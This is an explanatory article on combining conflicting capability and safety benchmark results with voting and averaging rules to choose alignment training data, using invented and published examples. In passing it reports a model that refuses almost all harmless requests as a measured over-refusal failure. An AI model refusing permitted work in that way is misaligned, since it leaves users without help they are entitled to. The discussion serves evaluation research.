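# Combining conflicting safety and capability benchmarks to choose training data

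## Choosing one training dataset from many benchmark results

Developers of language models choose much of their training data by experiment. They train a model on each candidate dataset, run every model through standard tests (benchmarks), and use the results to choose a dataset. Usually no model does best on every benchmark. For example, one dataset may produce a model that is better at arithmetic, while another produces a model that refuses more requests for help with a crime. The developer can train the final model on only one of these datasets. To choose between them, the developer needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that combines all the scores, or the rankings they imply, into one ranking or one choice.

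Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's votes or judgments into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two 18th-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to rank models. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed voting procedures to replace the usual averaging of benchmark scores, arguing that averaging rests on an unstated utilitarian principle. The same procedures apply to training data if the developer judges each dataset by the model it produces.

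### From candidate datasets to a table of scores

The developer begins with a partly trained model and several *candidate datasets*, which are datasets or mixtures that might be used for the next round of training. The first step is to remove training examples that overlap with the test questions, since a model's score means little if it has already seen the questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that splits each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops any training example that matches at least half of those runs.

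Next the developer trains one copy of the model on each candidate dataset, keeping the rest of the training the same. The developer runs the same benchmarks on every copy and puts the results in a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each dataset. The developer then applies an aggregation rule to the table to choose the dataset for the real training run.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with five public datasets and 14 benchmarks. When the starting model was a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, TuluDPO gave the best result on seven benchmarks, ORPO on three, Code-Preference-Pairs on three and HelpSteer on one. TuluDPO also had the highest average, 53.96 against 52.09 for ORPO, so the choice was fairly easy. But nearly all the benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, and none measured whether the model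 would refuse a harmful request.

Datasets don't always have the effect their contents suggest, so reading the data is not a reliable substitute for training on it. When the *Olmo 3* team gave coding prompts a larger share of one mixture, the score on a coding benchmark fell from 68.5 to 51.7. The team eventually built nine mixtures by hand, based on such trials, and tested them against a near-uniform sample of the whole pool.

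### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The candidate datasets contain alignment data, the examples used to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous ones. A *demonstration* is a prompt with a good answer, which the model learns to imitate. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a widely used way to train on such pairs, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. It doesn't need a separate reward model to score the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the same institute, uses demonstrations first and preference pairs second, and the developer has to choose a dataset for each stage.

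The answer labelled "chosen" is not always safer or better than the one labelled "rejected". People can mark the better of two answers, a reward model can pick the best and worst of a batch, or the developer can label a stronger model's answer as chosen and their own model's as rejected. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared such recipes and found that some produced models with similar scores on general tasks but very different scores under attack. Djuhera and colleagues checked their pairs with an independent reward model, which agreed with the labels only 70–80% of the time in four of the five datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, "rejected" means less helpful, so the rejected answer is frequently the safer one, according to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). A developer who trusted the labels and skipped the safety tests could easily train the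 model to prefer less safe answers.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most capability benchmarks have answers that a program can check. MMLU contains exam questions in dozens of subjects, GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks where the model's code has to pass tests.

Safety benchmarks are more varied. The simplest kind gives the model openly harmful requests and counts the refusals. The version of HarmBench that *Olmo 3* uses has 320 such requests, on subjects from cybercrime to harassment. A jailbreak benchmark presents harmful requests using tricks meant to get past the model's training, such as an odd encoding or a role-playing script. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, but researchers define success differently. Wang and colleagues had another model grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness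 and counted only the 5s as successes.

A model can score well on both kinds by refusing everything, so developers also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and 200 that are dangerous. WildJailbreak-Test writes both harmful and harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. *Olmo 3* reports that an open model called K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful requests in this test but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its average over the main safety benchmarks was still 88.5, the highest in the comparison.

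Truthfulness is harder to classify. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. *Tulu 3* lists it under knowledge, though it sounds like a safety test, and *DOG-DPO* (2026), a study of DPO for safety training, lists it under utility. *DOG-DPO* also lists ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, under utility, while *Olmo 3* counts it as a safety benchmark. These labels matter a lot if a developer rejects every dataset with a low safety score, but they don't affect a plain average of all the scores.

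Higher is better for some of these scores and lower is better for others, sometimes on the same benchmark. For XSTest, *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports the percentage of harmless prompts that the model fails to answer in full, so lower is better, while *Olmo 3* reports accuracy, so higher is better. From here on, higher is always better, so the table gives over-refusal as the percentage of harmless requests that the model answers.

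### Benchmarks as voters

Each row of the table ranks the candidate datasets, and this ranking is the benchmark's *verdict*. We can therefore treat the table as an election in which the benchmarks are voters, the datasets are candidates and the verdicts are ballots. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats leaderboards the same way, with models as the candidates. (The paper calls the voters "datasets", meaning test sets, but here a dataset is always something to train on.) It also distinguishes *ordinal rules*, which use only the order of the scores, from *cardinal rules*, which also use their size. An ordinal rule must therefore give the same result for any two tables with the same verdicts, even if the gaps between scores differ.

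The most familiar ordinal method compares datasets two at a time. Dataset X beats dataset Y by *pairwise majority* if more benchmarks rank X above Y than Y above X. A *Condorcet winner* is a dataset that beats every other dataset. (This definition is stricter than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, which also allows ties.) TuluDPO was a Condorcet winner in the Llama experiment above. It beat ORPO by ten benchmarks to four, and each of the other three datasets by a wider margin. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) regard pairwise majority as the most reasonable way to compare two candidates at a time. Its well-known drawback is that the majorities can form a cycle that leaves no winner.

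*Pareto dominance* is a stricter relation. X dominates Y if X scores at least as high as Y on every benchmark and higher on at least one. This comparison is hard to dispute because it doesn't require weighing arithmetic against refusal. Weak Pareto, a closely related condition, requires a rule to rank X above Y whenever X scores higher on every benchmark. It is one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that no procedure can meet all of the theorem's conditions except in the very simplest cases.

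### Where the analogy with voting fails

One of the best arguments for majority rule is about fairness to voters, and it doesn't apply to benchmarks, which have no rights. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds in the right direction when votes change. Equal treatment of voters is very hard to give up when they are citizens, but a developer can count a test of weapons-related requests three times and a trivia quiz once without wronging anyone.

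The set of benchmarks can also change. *Olmo 3* dropped benchmarks from its previous suite because they were noisy or because models had come close to the maximum score, and replaced them with harder ones. This is good practice, but it means that someone decides how much each concern counts, even when every benchmark has equal weight. *Tulu 3*, for example, gives equal weight to each of twelve scores. Two of the twelve are HumanEval and a variant of it, HumanEval+, while six safety tests share a single score.

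Developers can also include data that lowers the average benchmark score. In *Olmo 3*, adding safety demonstrations to a small trial mixture lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the eight additions tested. The final mixture still includes about 110,000 safety prompts out of 2.15 million, which seems reasonable because none of the benchmarks measured safety.

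A second argument for majority rule concerns accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The theorem might apply to benchmarks that all measure the same thing with some error, and three arithmetic tests might come close to that. A coding test and a refusal test measure different things, so when they rank two datasets differently, both rankings may well be right.

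Finally, unlike a ballot, which only ranks the options, benchmark scores also show how far apart they are. Arrow built his theory on rankings because he thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences had no meaning. The economist Amartya Sen replied that judging which option is better for society may justify, or even require, using more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using only rankings is easier to defend for voting than for this kind of evaluation. Choosing a dataset is surely evaluation. A developer who looks only at the order of the datasets on each benchmark ignores the size of the differences between their scores, although a point on one benchmark isn't necessarily worth a point on another.

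### Example One

The following numbers are invented. A developer has three candidate datasets, A, B and C, and five benchmarks. K1, K2 and K3 measure capability. S1 is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, and S2 is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers.

| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 (capability) | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| K2 (capability) | 62 | 61 | 55 |
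| K3 (capability) | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| S1 (refusing harmful requests) | 60 | 88 | 86 |
| S2 (answering harmless requests) | 75 | 85 | 80 |

Dataset A scores highest on all three capability benchmarks, followed by B and then C. On both safety benchmarks, B scores highest, followed by C and then A. A therefore beats B on three benchmarks to two, and beats C by the same count, which makes A the Condorcet winner. B dominates C because it scores higher on all five benchmarks, so there is no reason to choose C when B is available.

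The sizes of the gaps favor B. A's three wins over B are by 2, 1 and 3 points, 6 in total, while its two losses are by 28 and 10 points, 38 in total. The model trained on A complies with 40 of every 100 harmful requests, compared with 12 for the model trained on B. It also refuses more harmless requests, 25 in 100 compared with 15, so A is not simply the more permissive dataset.

A's majority is also narrow. If the one-point gap on K2 were reversed, B would be the Condorcet winner. A one-point gap is small, since repeated runs of the same model typically had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.5 points on the three noisiest benchmarks in *Olmo 3*. Two more refusal tests with the same result as S1 would also give B a majority, four to three.

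There are still reasons to train on A. It is ahead on every capability benchmark, and the developer may have spent months trying to gain those few points. If a separate filter already catches most harmful requests before they reach the model, the 28-point difference on S1 may matter much less than it seems. Comparing 38 with 6 is also meaningful only if points on the five benchmarks are comparable, which nobody has yet shown.

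## Turning benchmark scores into comparable verdicts

Dataset A's 3–2 majority over B in Example One depends on decisions the developer made before counting votes. The developer chose a metric for each benchmark, treated a one-point lead as a win, trained one model on each dataset and gave every benchmark one vote. Each decision is open to dispute, and changing just one can change the winner.

### Choosing a metric and a direction

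Scores for which lower is better are easy to reverse, but it isn't always clear which direction is better. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) counts high accuracy on it as a low safety score. A developer building a model for biologists might count high accuracy on the biology questions as a capability.

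One benchmark can also have several metrics that rank the candidates differently. R-Judge gives a model records of AI agents at work and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored below this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the always-unsafe model 0.5. A dataset that taught a model to call every record unsafe would therefore score reasonably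 well on F1 but no better than guessing on balanced accuracy.

### How large a gap counts as a win

Suppose the developer in Example One treats gaps of less than 4 points as ties. A leads B by 2, 1 and 3 points on the three capability benchmarks, so all three wins become ties. B's leads of 28 and 10 points on the safety benchmarks still count. B now beats A 2–0 instead of losing 3–2. B also beats C 3–0, which makes B the Condorcet winner.

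| Gaps treated as ties | Benchmarks for A | Benchmarks for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Under 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| Under 3 points | 1 | 2 |
| Under 4 points | 0 | 2 |

The developer should fix the margin before looking at the scores, because moving it a point or two can change the verdict to a win for A, a tie or a win for B.

A margin can also produce verdicts that don't form a ranking, even one with ties. On K3, datasets A, B and C score 50, 47 and 45. With a 4-point margin, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A rule that needs a full ranking from every benchmark therefore can't use K3 as it stands. Pairwise majority can, because it compares only two datasets at a time.

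The best basis for a margin is the noise in the scores. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some data. If both datasets are that noisy, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. Assuming a normal distribution, two equally good datasets would then score 4 or more points apart about 16% of the time. If the developer trains three models on each dataset and averages their scores, this would happen only about 1.4% of the time. Fine-tuning runs may vary less because they all start from the same partly trained model, but the developer has to run a few seeds to find out.

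The precision of a score also depends on the number of test questions. The standard error of a success rate can be up to 5 points with 100 questions, but is at most half a point with 10,000. It would therefore be better to set a separate margin for each benchmark, though published results often give little help in setting them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that many benchmark comparisons lack the uncertainty analysis needed to support strong claims. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review, lists what to look for: agreement between graders, sensitivity to seeds and prompt wording, and statistical uncertainty.

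Treating small differences as ties discards information. A leads B on all three capability benchmarks, and three small leads in the same direction are better evidence than one. If the noise on the three benchmarks is independent, A's average lead of 2 points has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 for a single benchmark. This is still weak evidence, but a developer who cares a lot about capability might reasonably want to run another seed before dismissing the lead.

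Even a gap that isn't due to noise may be too small to matter, which is another reason to use a margin. Two points might matter on a test of weapons-related requests but not on an arithmetic test, so the margins could differ for this reason as well.

### When most benchmarks barely differ

*More is Less*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, provides a real case in which the choice between recipes for preference pairs makes little difference on nearly all the benchmarks. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model on 100,000 demonstrations, half general and half about safety, and then used DPO on pairs built from 10,000 prompts. Every recipe used the same prompts, and only the answers differed.

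In the Self+RM recipe, the model in training writes all the answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. Peer+RM and All+RM work the same way, but Peer+RM uses answers from six models and All+RM uses answers from eleven. In the other three recipes, the rejected answer comes from the model in training and the chosen answer from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the human-chosen answers in the original dataset.

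The recipes made little difference on five general tasks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande). Averages for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 56 to 58, and every recipe averaged 63 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Attack success rates varied much more, from 16% to 64% for Llama and from 29% to 68% for Qwen. The table below shows the percentage of attacks that failed for Llama-3.1-8B, so higher is better.

| Source of the answers | Average of five general tasks | TruthfulQA | Attacks that failed |
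|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen + own | 57 | 48 | 36 |
| GPT-4o + own | 58 | 49 | 44 |
| Larger model + own | 56 | 47 | 50 |
| Eleven models (All+RM) | 58 | 46 | 70 |
| Six models (Peer+RM) | 58 | 46 | 74 |
| Own only (Self+RM) | 58 | 45 | 84 |

The general scores and the attack results come from separate training runs. The researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, for the general tasks and from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, for the attacks. Because no single model has both sets of scores, the table is evidence about the recipes, but a developer could not count the scores as votes.

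TruthfulQA tends to favor the data that does worse under attack. In all six models, pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own gave a higher TruthfulQA score than Self+RM, by 4 to 11 points, but also a higher attack success rate, by 29 to 49 points. Using a 4-point margin for ties doesn't fix this, because in five of the six models it makes every other general task a tie. TruthfulQA is then the only one with a winner, and that winner is the less safe recipe. Adding the attack test would make the result 1–1, even though the gap on that test is more than three times the TruthfulQA gap.

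Without a margin, benchmarks whose differences are only noise can outvote the one that is informative. Suppose two datasets are equally good on five general tasks, so the winner on each is decided by a coin toss, and a sixth benchmark reliably favors the safer dataset. The safer dataset needs to win at least three of the five tosses for a majority, which happens half the time. It ties 31% of the time and loses 19% of the time. With fifteen such tasks, it loses 30% of the time. A developer who adds general benchmarks to be thorough can therefore make the choice worse if the datasets don't really differ on them.

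The informative benchmark can also be wrong, depending on how the replies are graded. For Llama-2-7B, a keyword-based grader gave All+RM the lowest attack success rate of any recipe, 42%, compared with 66% for Self+RM. When GPT-4o graded the replies, the order reversed, with 25% for All+RM and 10% for Self+RM. For one Mistral model trained with Peer+RM, the rate was 89% with one grader and 3% with the other. No choice of margin could resolve a disagreement that large, so the developer would have to read some of the replies.

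The reason the recipes differ so much under attack is not settled. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers nearly perfectly. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of safety. In the human-chosen recipe, they tried matching answer lengths, removing formatting marks and matching relevance scores. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively, so none of these differences was the main cause.

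### How well small trial runs predict the better dataset

Training several full-size models on every dataset is expensive, so developers often run their trials on smaller ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well this works for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text (corpora), in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. They measured *decision accuracy*, the share of all pairs of corpora in which the corpus that scores higher with the small model also scores higher with the largest models, averaged over seeds. Guessing would give 50%. Ranking corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tasks gave about 80%, which means that about 60 of the 300 pairs were in the wrong order.

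The compute needed for reliable decisions varied widely by task. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, needed about 100,000 times less than the full-size runs. MMLU also needed little compute, HellaSwag needed far more, and SocialIQA was difficult to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, decisions were little better than guesses until the researchers used partly trained versions of the full-size models.

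Magnusson and colleagues trace much of this to two quantities, the noise between seeds and the spread between corpora. MMLU works well because repeated runs agree closely, and ARC Easy works well because scores differ widely between corpora. A developer can compute the same two quantities for candidate datasets, and there is little reason to give a vote to a benchmark whose spread is no larger than its noise.

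A different metric can sometimes make such a benchmark useful. Small models solve almost none of the programming problems in HumanEval, so their accuracy can't be used to compare training data. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct solution instead raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The same change didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks. Extrapolating from curves fitted to several model sizes was no better than ranking the corpora at one small size, in any of the eight versions tested.

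Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, got better results with the same corpora. They measured how well a small model predicted each next token in worked solutions written by a larger model. Their best measure was the share of tokens that appeared among the small model's top five guesses, with common tokens counting more. It ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the compute for the full-size model. Ranking by benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy. However, the researchers chose this measure from 80 after seeing the results. Other measures did best in their other experiments, so a developer with new corpora should probably expect less than 85%.

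None of the ten tasks in either study measures safety, so the results don't show whether a small model's refusals predict a large model's. It would be risky to assume that they do, because a very small model can hardly follow a harmful request, let alone refuse it for the right reason.

Having an AI agent inspect the data without training anything takes even less compute. In *DataSense-Bench*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours and one GPU to pick five groups of examples from a pool and rank them by expected usefulness. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on each group. On a test of tool use, the groups that six agents ranked first beat a random selection by 0.35 to 1.78 points. The score for random selection had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. On a test of command-line tasks, the first choices of ten agents ranged from 0.55 points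 below random selection to 0.99 above it.

The agents' rankings were unreliable too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the best of its five groups in all three tool-use runs, but in only one of three command-line runs. The groups came from a single pool and may have been too similar to rank, so whole datasets from different sources could be easier to rank. For now, there is little reason to rely on an agent's judgment of the data instead of a trial run.

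### Benchmarks that count twice

With one vote per benchmark, capability has three votes in Example One and safety has two. If K2 were a lightly edited copy of K1, the developer could reasonably merge them, and A and B would tie 2–2. If the developer instead gave capability and safety one vote each, A and B would tie 1–1, and B would win with any extra weight on safety. In one real comparison of datasets, which dataset has the highest average depends on two nearly identical coding tests.

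To merge duplicates, the developer has to know which benchmarks measure the same thing, and their labels aren't a good guide. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 capability and safety benchmarks rank 53 models. Knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as with each other, so a table with both may count one ability twice. But safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated orders. Merging three refusal tests into one vote could therefore discard real differences between their results.

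Benchmarks can also duplicate each other by sharing a scoring method. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model to grade free-form answers, and that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) suggests one reason. It tested four AI judges and found that each judge's style score predicted its overall score almost perfectly. Five safety tests that use the same judge may therefore all be partly measuring style.

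Some published scores already combine several benchmarks, such as HELM Safety, which averages five safety benchmarks. A developer who enters such an average as one row of the table accepts the weight it gives each benchmark without seeing it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HELM Safety score, argues for first checking whether a component such as HarmBench measures a single property.

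A handful of candidate datasets is too few for the developer to measure the overlap between benchmarks by checking which ones rank the datasets alike. Wang, Han and colleagues compared two agent-safety scores across seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. So the developer mostly has to rely on judgment about what the tests contain and on correlations from larger collections of models.

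### Safety benchmarks that mostly track capability

Ren and colleagues used such a collection to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, put them on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

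| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods) | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's view) | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. If each benchmark counts as one vote, a table with ETHICS, TruthfulQA and one jailbreak test may contain only one vote on safety that is distinct from capability.

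Later work partly supports this. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a common bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A model can get a BBQ question wrong because of a stereotype or because it fails to notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Over-refusal tests, however, did measure something distinct. Wang, Han and colleagues found that the result can depend on the metric, even within one benchmark. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. They also found that AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, agreed strongly with a separate jailbreak test after they adjusted for general knowledge, so some safety scores evidently agree with each other for reasons other than capability.

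These correlations all come from comparing different models, often of very different sizes, whereas the candidate datasets all go into the same model. Larger models usually do better on both TruthfulQA and MMLU, but changing the preference data can push the two scores in opposite directions. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on their various recipes, the recipe with the highest TruthfulQA score (50) had the lowest MMLU score (37). It would therefore be a mistake to delete TruthfulQA from the table as a duplicate of MMLU, and users benefit from true answers however the test is labelled. But a good TruthfulQA score shouldn't replace a test of how the model handles harmful requests.

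### Learning the weights from preferences

A developer could try to learn the weights instead of setting them by hand. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called BenchAlign. It starts from pairs of models where one is known to be preferred. Each test question gets a weight, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its results. If the preferred model scores *s*₁ and the other scores *s*₂, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))), which is close to zero when the preferred model is well ahead and grows when it is behind. The method adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty.

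Gutierrez and colleagues learned weights from small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. With helpfulness as the target, the learned weights ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.2% for the unweighted benchmarks. Part of this gain comes from ignoring irrelevant tests, since the best single task out of 52 reached 67.5%. When the preferences came from a different reward model, the learned weights did no better than the best single task, and both reached about 62%.

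These experiments simulated preferences by using reward models to score each model's answers, and no person compared the models. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, while a developer with nine candidate datasets has only nine models. Twenty models were enough when the researchers chose them using the results, but nobody yet knows how to choose them in advance. The developer could use weights learned from public models, but these may not suit models that differ only in their alignment data.

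Learned weights also reflect the values of whoever or whatever supplied the preferences. If the raters reward helpfulness and seldom see a dangerous request, their preferences give the method little basis for giving much weight to refusing dangerous requests. The developer would still have to decide whose preferences to use and what to ask them about, which may not be easier than choosing the weights.

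### Fine-tuning on each task before testing

Benchmarks might conflict partly because models have had different amounts of training on similar tasks. A model trained on many exam questions will do well on exams, even if another model would overtake it after a little fine-tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training examples before testing it on that benchmark, then compared the rankings with those from ordinary testing.

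Agreement improved for 95% of benchmark pairs. Average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about the order of roughly 13% of model pairs, down from about 25%. Among mathematics benchmarks, average tau rose from 0.56 to 0.82. The claim that conflict shrinks is therefore well supported for these tests, though some conflict remains.

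The method takes a lot of compute, since it required fine-tuning 1,464 models, and it works only for benchmarks that come with training examples. It may still be worthwhile for choosing a pretraining corpus. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt point out that people usually specialize a model for their own use, so how well it can perform after fine-tuning may matter more than its score on release.

Alignment data is different because it is meant to shape the model that people will use. Extra training before each test could easily hide the differences between datasets the developer wants to measure. The 24 benchmarks also include no safety tests, and the method seems least suitable for measuring refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores. Under train-before-test, the developer would train one copy of the model to refuse harmful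 requests before the refusal test, and another to answer harmless requests before the over-refusal test. Both copies might do well, and the two rankings of the datasets might then agree. But the developer can release only one model, and it has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

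## Averages, safety floors and worst-case rules

Dataset A wins Example One by pairwise majority, although the model trained on it complies with 40 of every 100 harmful requests. Majority voting ignores how badly a dataset loses. Cardinal rules take this into account, but each one depends on an assumption about how scores on different benchmarks compare.

### The weighted mean

Let *x*ᵢ(*d*) be the score of dataset *d* on benchmark *i*, and give each benchmark a weight *w*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted mean is

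M(*d*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*d*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*d*) + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ(*d*)

and the developer chooses the dataset with the highest mean. With equal weights, A averages 63.4, B 69.8 and C 65.2, so B wins and A comes last.

The mean assumes that the benchmarks have comparable units. A point gained on benchmark *j* makes up for *w*ⱼ/*w*ᵢ points lost on benchmark *i*, whatever the current scores. But the benchmarks don't need a common zero. If K3 were easier and every dataset scored 30 points higher on it, all three means would rise by 6 and the ranking would stay the same.

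This fixed exchange rate allows a capability gain to offset a safety loss. A trails B by 32 points in total, so if A scored 11 points higher on each of the three capability benchmarks, it would have the higher mean, 70.0 against 69.8. The model trained on A would still comply with 40 of every 100 harmful requests. Some trade-offs of this kind are reasonable, since hardly anyone would give up 11 points of capability to refuse one more harmful request in a thousand. But the mean gives the fortieth point of safety lost the same weight as the first.

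The developer may not need exact weights. Suppose capability gets a share *w* of the total weight and safety gets the rest, with each share divided equally among the benchmarks in its group. A leads B by an average of 2 points on capability and trails it by an average of 19 on safety. A therefore beats B only if 2*w* > 19(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be above 19/21, or about 90%. C never wins, because B dominates it. B is the best choice whenever capability gets less than about 90% of the weight, so the developer doesn't need to settle whether the right share is 50% or 70%.

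Real cases can be closer. *DOG-DPO* uses the mean of two scores to compare methods for selecting preference pairs. Robustness is the average share of attacks that fail on four benchmarks, and utility is the average of TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. With 30,000 pairs and a small Gemma model, the paper's own method scored 0.7725 on robustness and 0.4710 on utility, while a simple clustering method scored 0.7485 and 0.4865. The paper's method has the higher mean, but clustering would score higher if utility had more than about 61% of the weight. Reasonable people could disagree about the right weight, and gaps of about 2 points may be noise.

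### How Olmix and Olmo 3 use averages

The Allen Institute for AI used an average to choose much of the pretraining data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which divides the available text into domains, such as web pages about software or literature, and looks for the best share of each. Each candidate is a list of shares, and there are infinitely many possible lists.

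The developer first trains small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures. The recommended number of models is at least 3(*m* + 1) for *m* domains, or 75 for the 24 web topics in the main experiments. The developer then measures each model's loss, in bits per byte, on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

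For each task, the developer then fits a formula that predicts the loss from the list of shares *p*:

f̂ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ · *p*)

where *c*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ are constants estimated from the small models. The chosen mixture minimizes

(1/*n*) Σ f̂ᵢ(*p*) + λ · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀), subject to *p*ⱼ ≤ *kN*ⱼ/*R* for every domain *j*.

The first term is the average predicted loss. The second is a penalty for moving away from *p*₀, the natural proportions of the text. The condition stops the mixture from repeating any domain more than *k* times, where *N*ⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain *j* and *R* is the number needed for training.

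All the tasks use the same unit, which makes this average easier to defend than an average of exam marks and refusal rates. But a bit saved on Python isn't necessarily worth a bit saved on trivia. The method also counts MMLU subsets and programming languages as separate tasks, so a benchmark split into more parts gets more weight. None of the 52 tasks measures safety.

Predicting each task separately and then averaging the predictions led to a better mixture than predicting the average directly. Models with 1 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.765 with the first approach and 0.774 with the second. The individual rows of the table are therefore useful even to a developer who only cares about the mean. When Chen and colleagues trained larger models, a mixture chosen with a moderate penalty (λ = 0.05) gave better results than the one with the lowest predicted loss, probably because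 the exact minimum depends partly on errors in the predictions.

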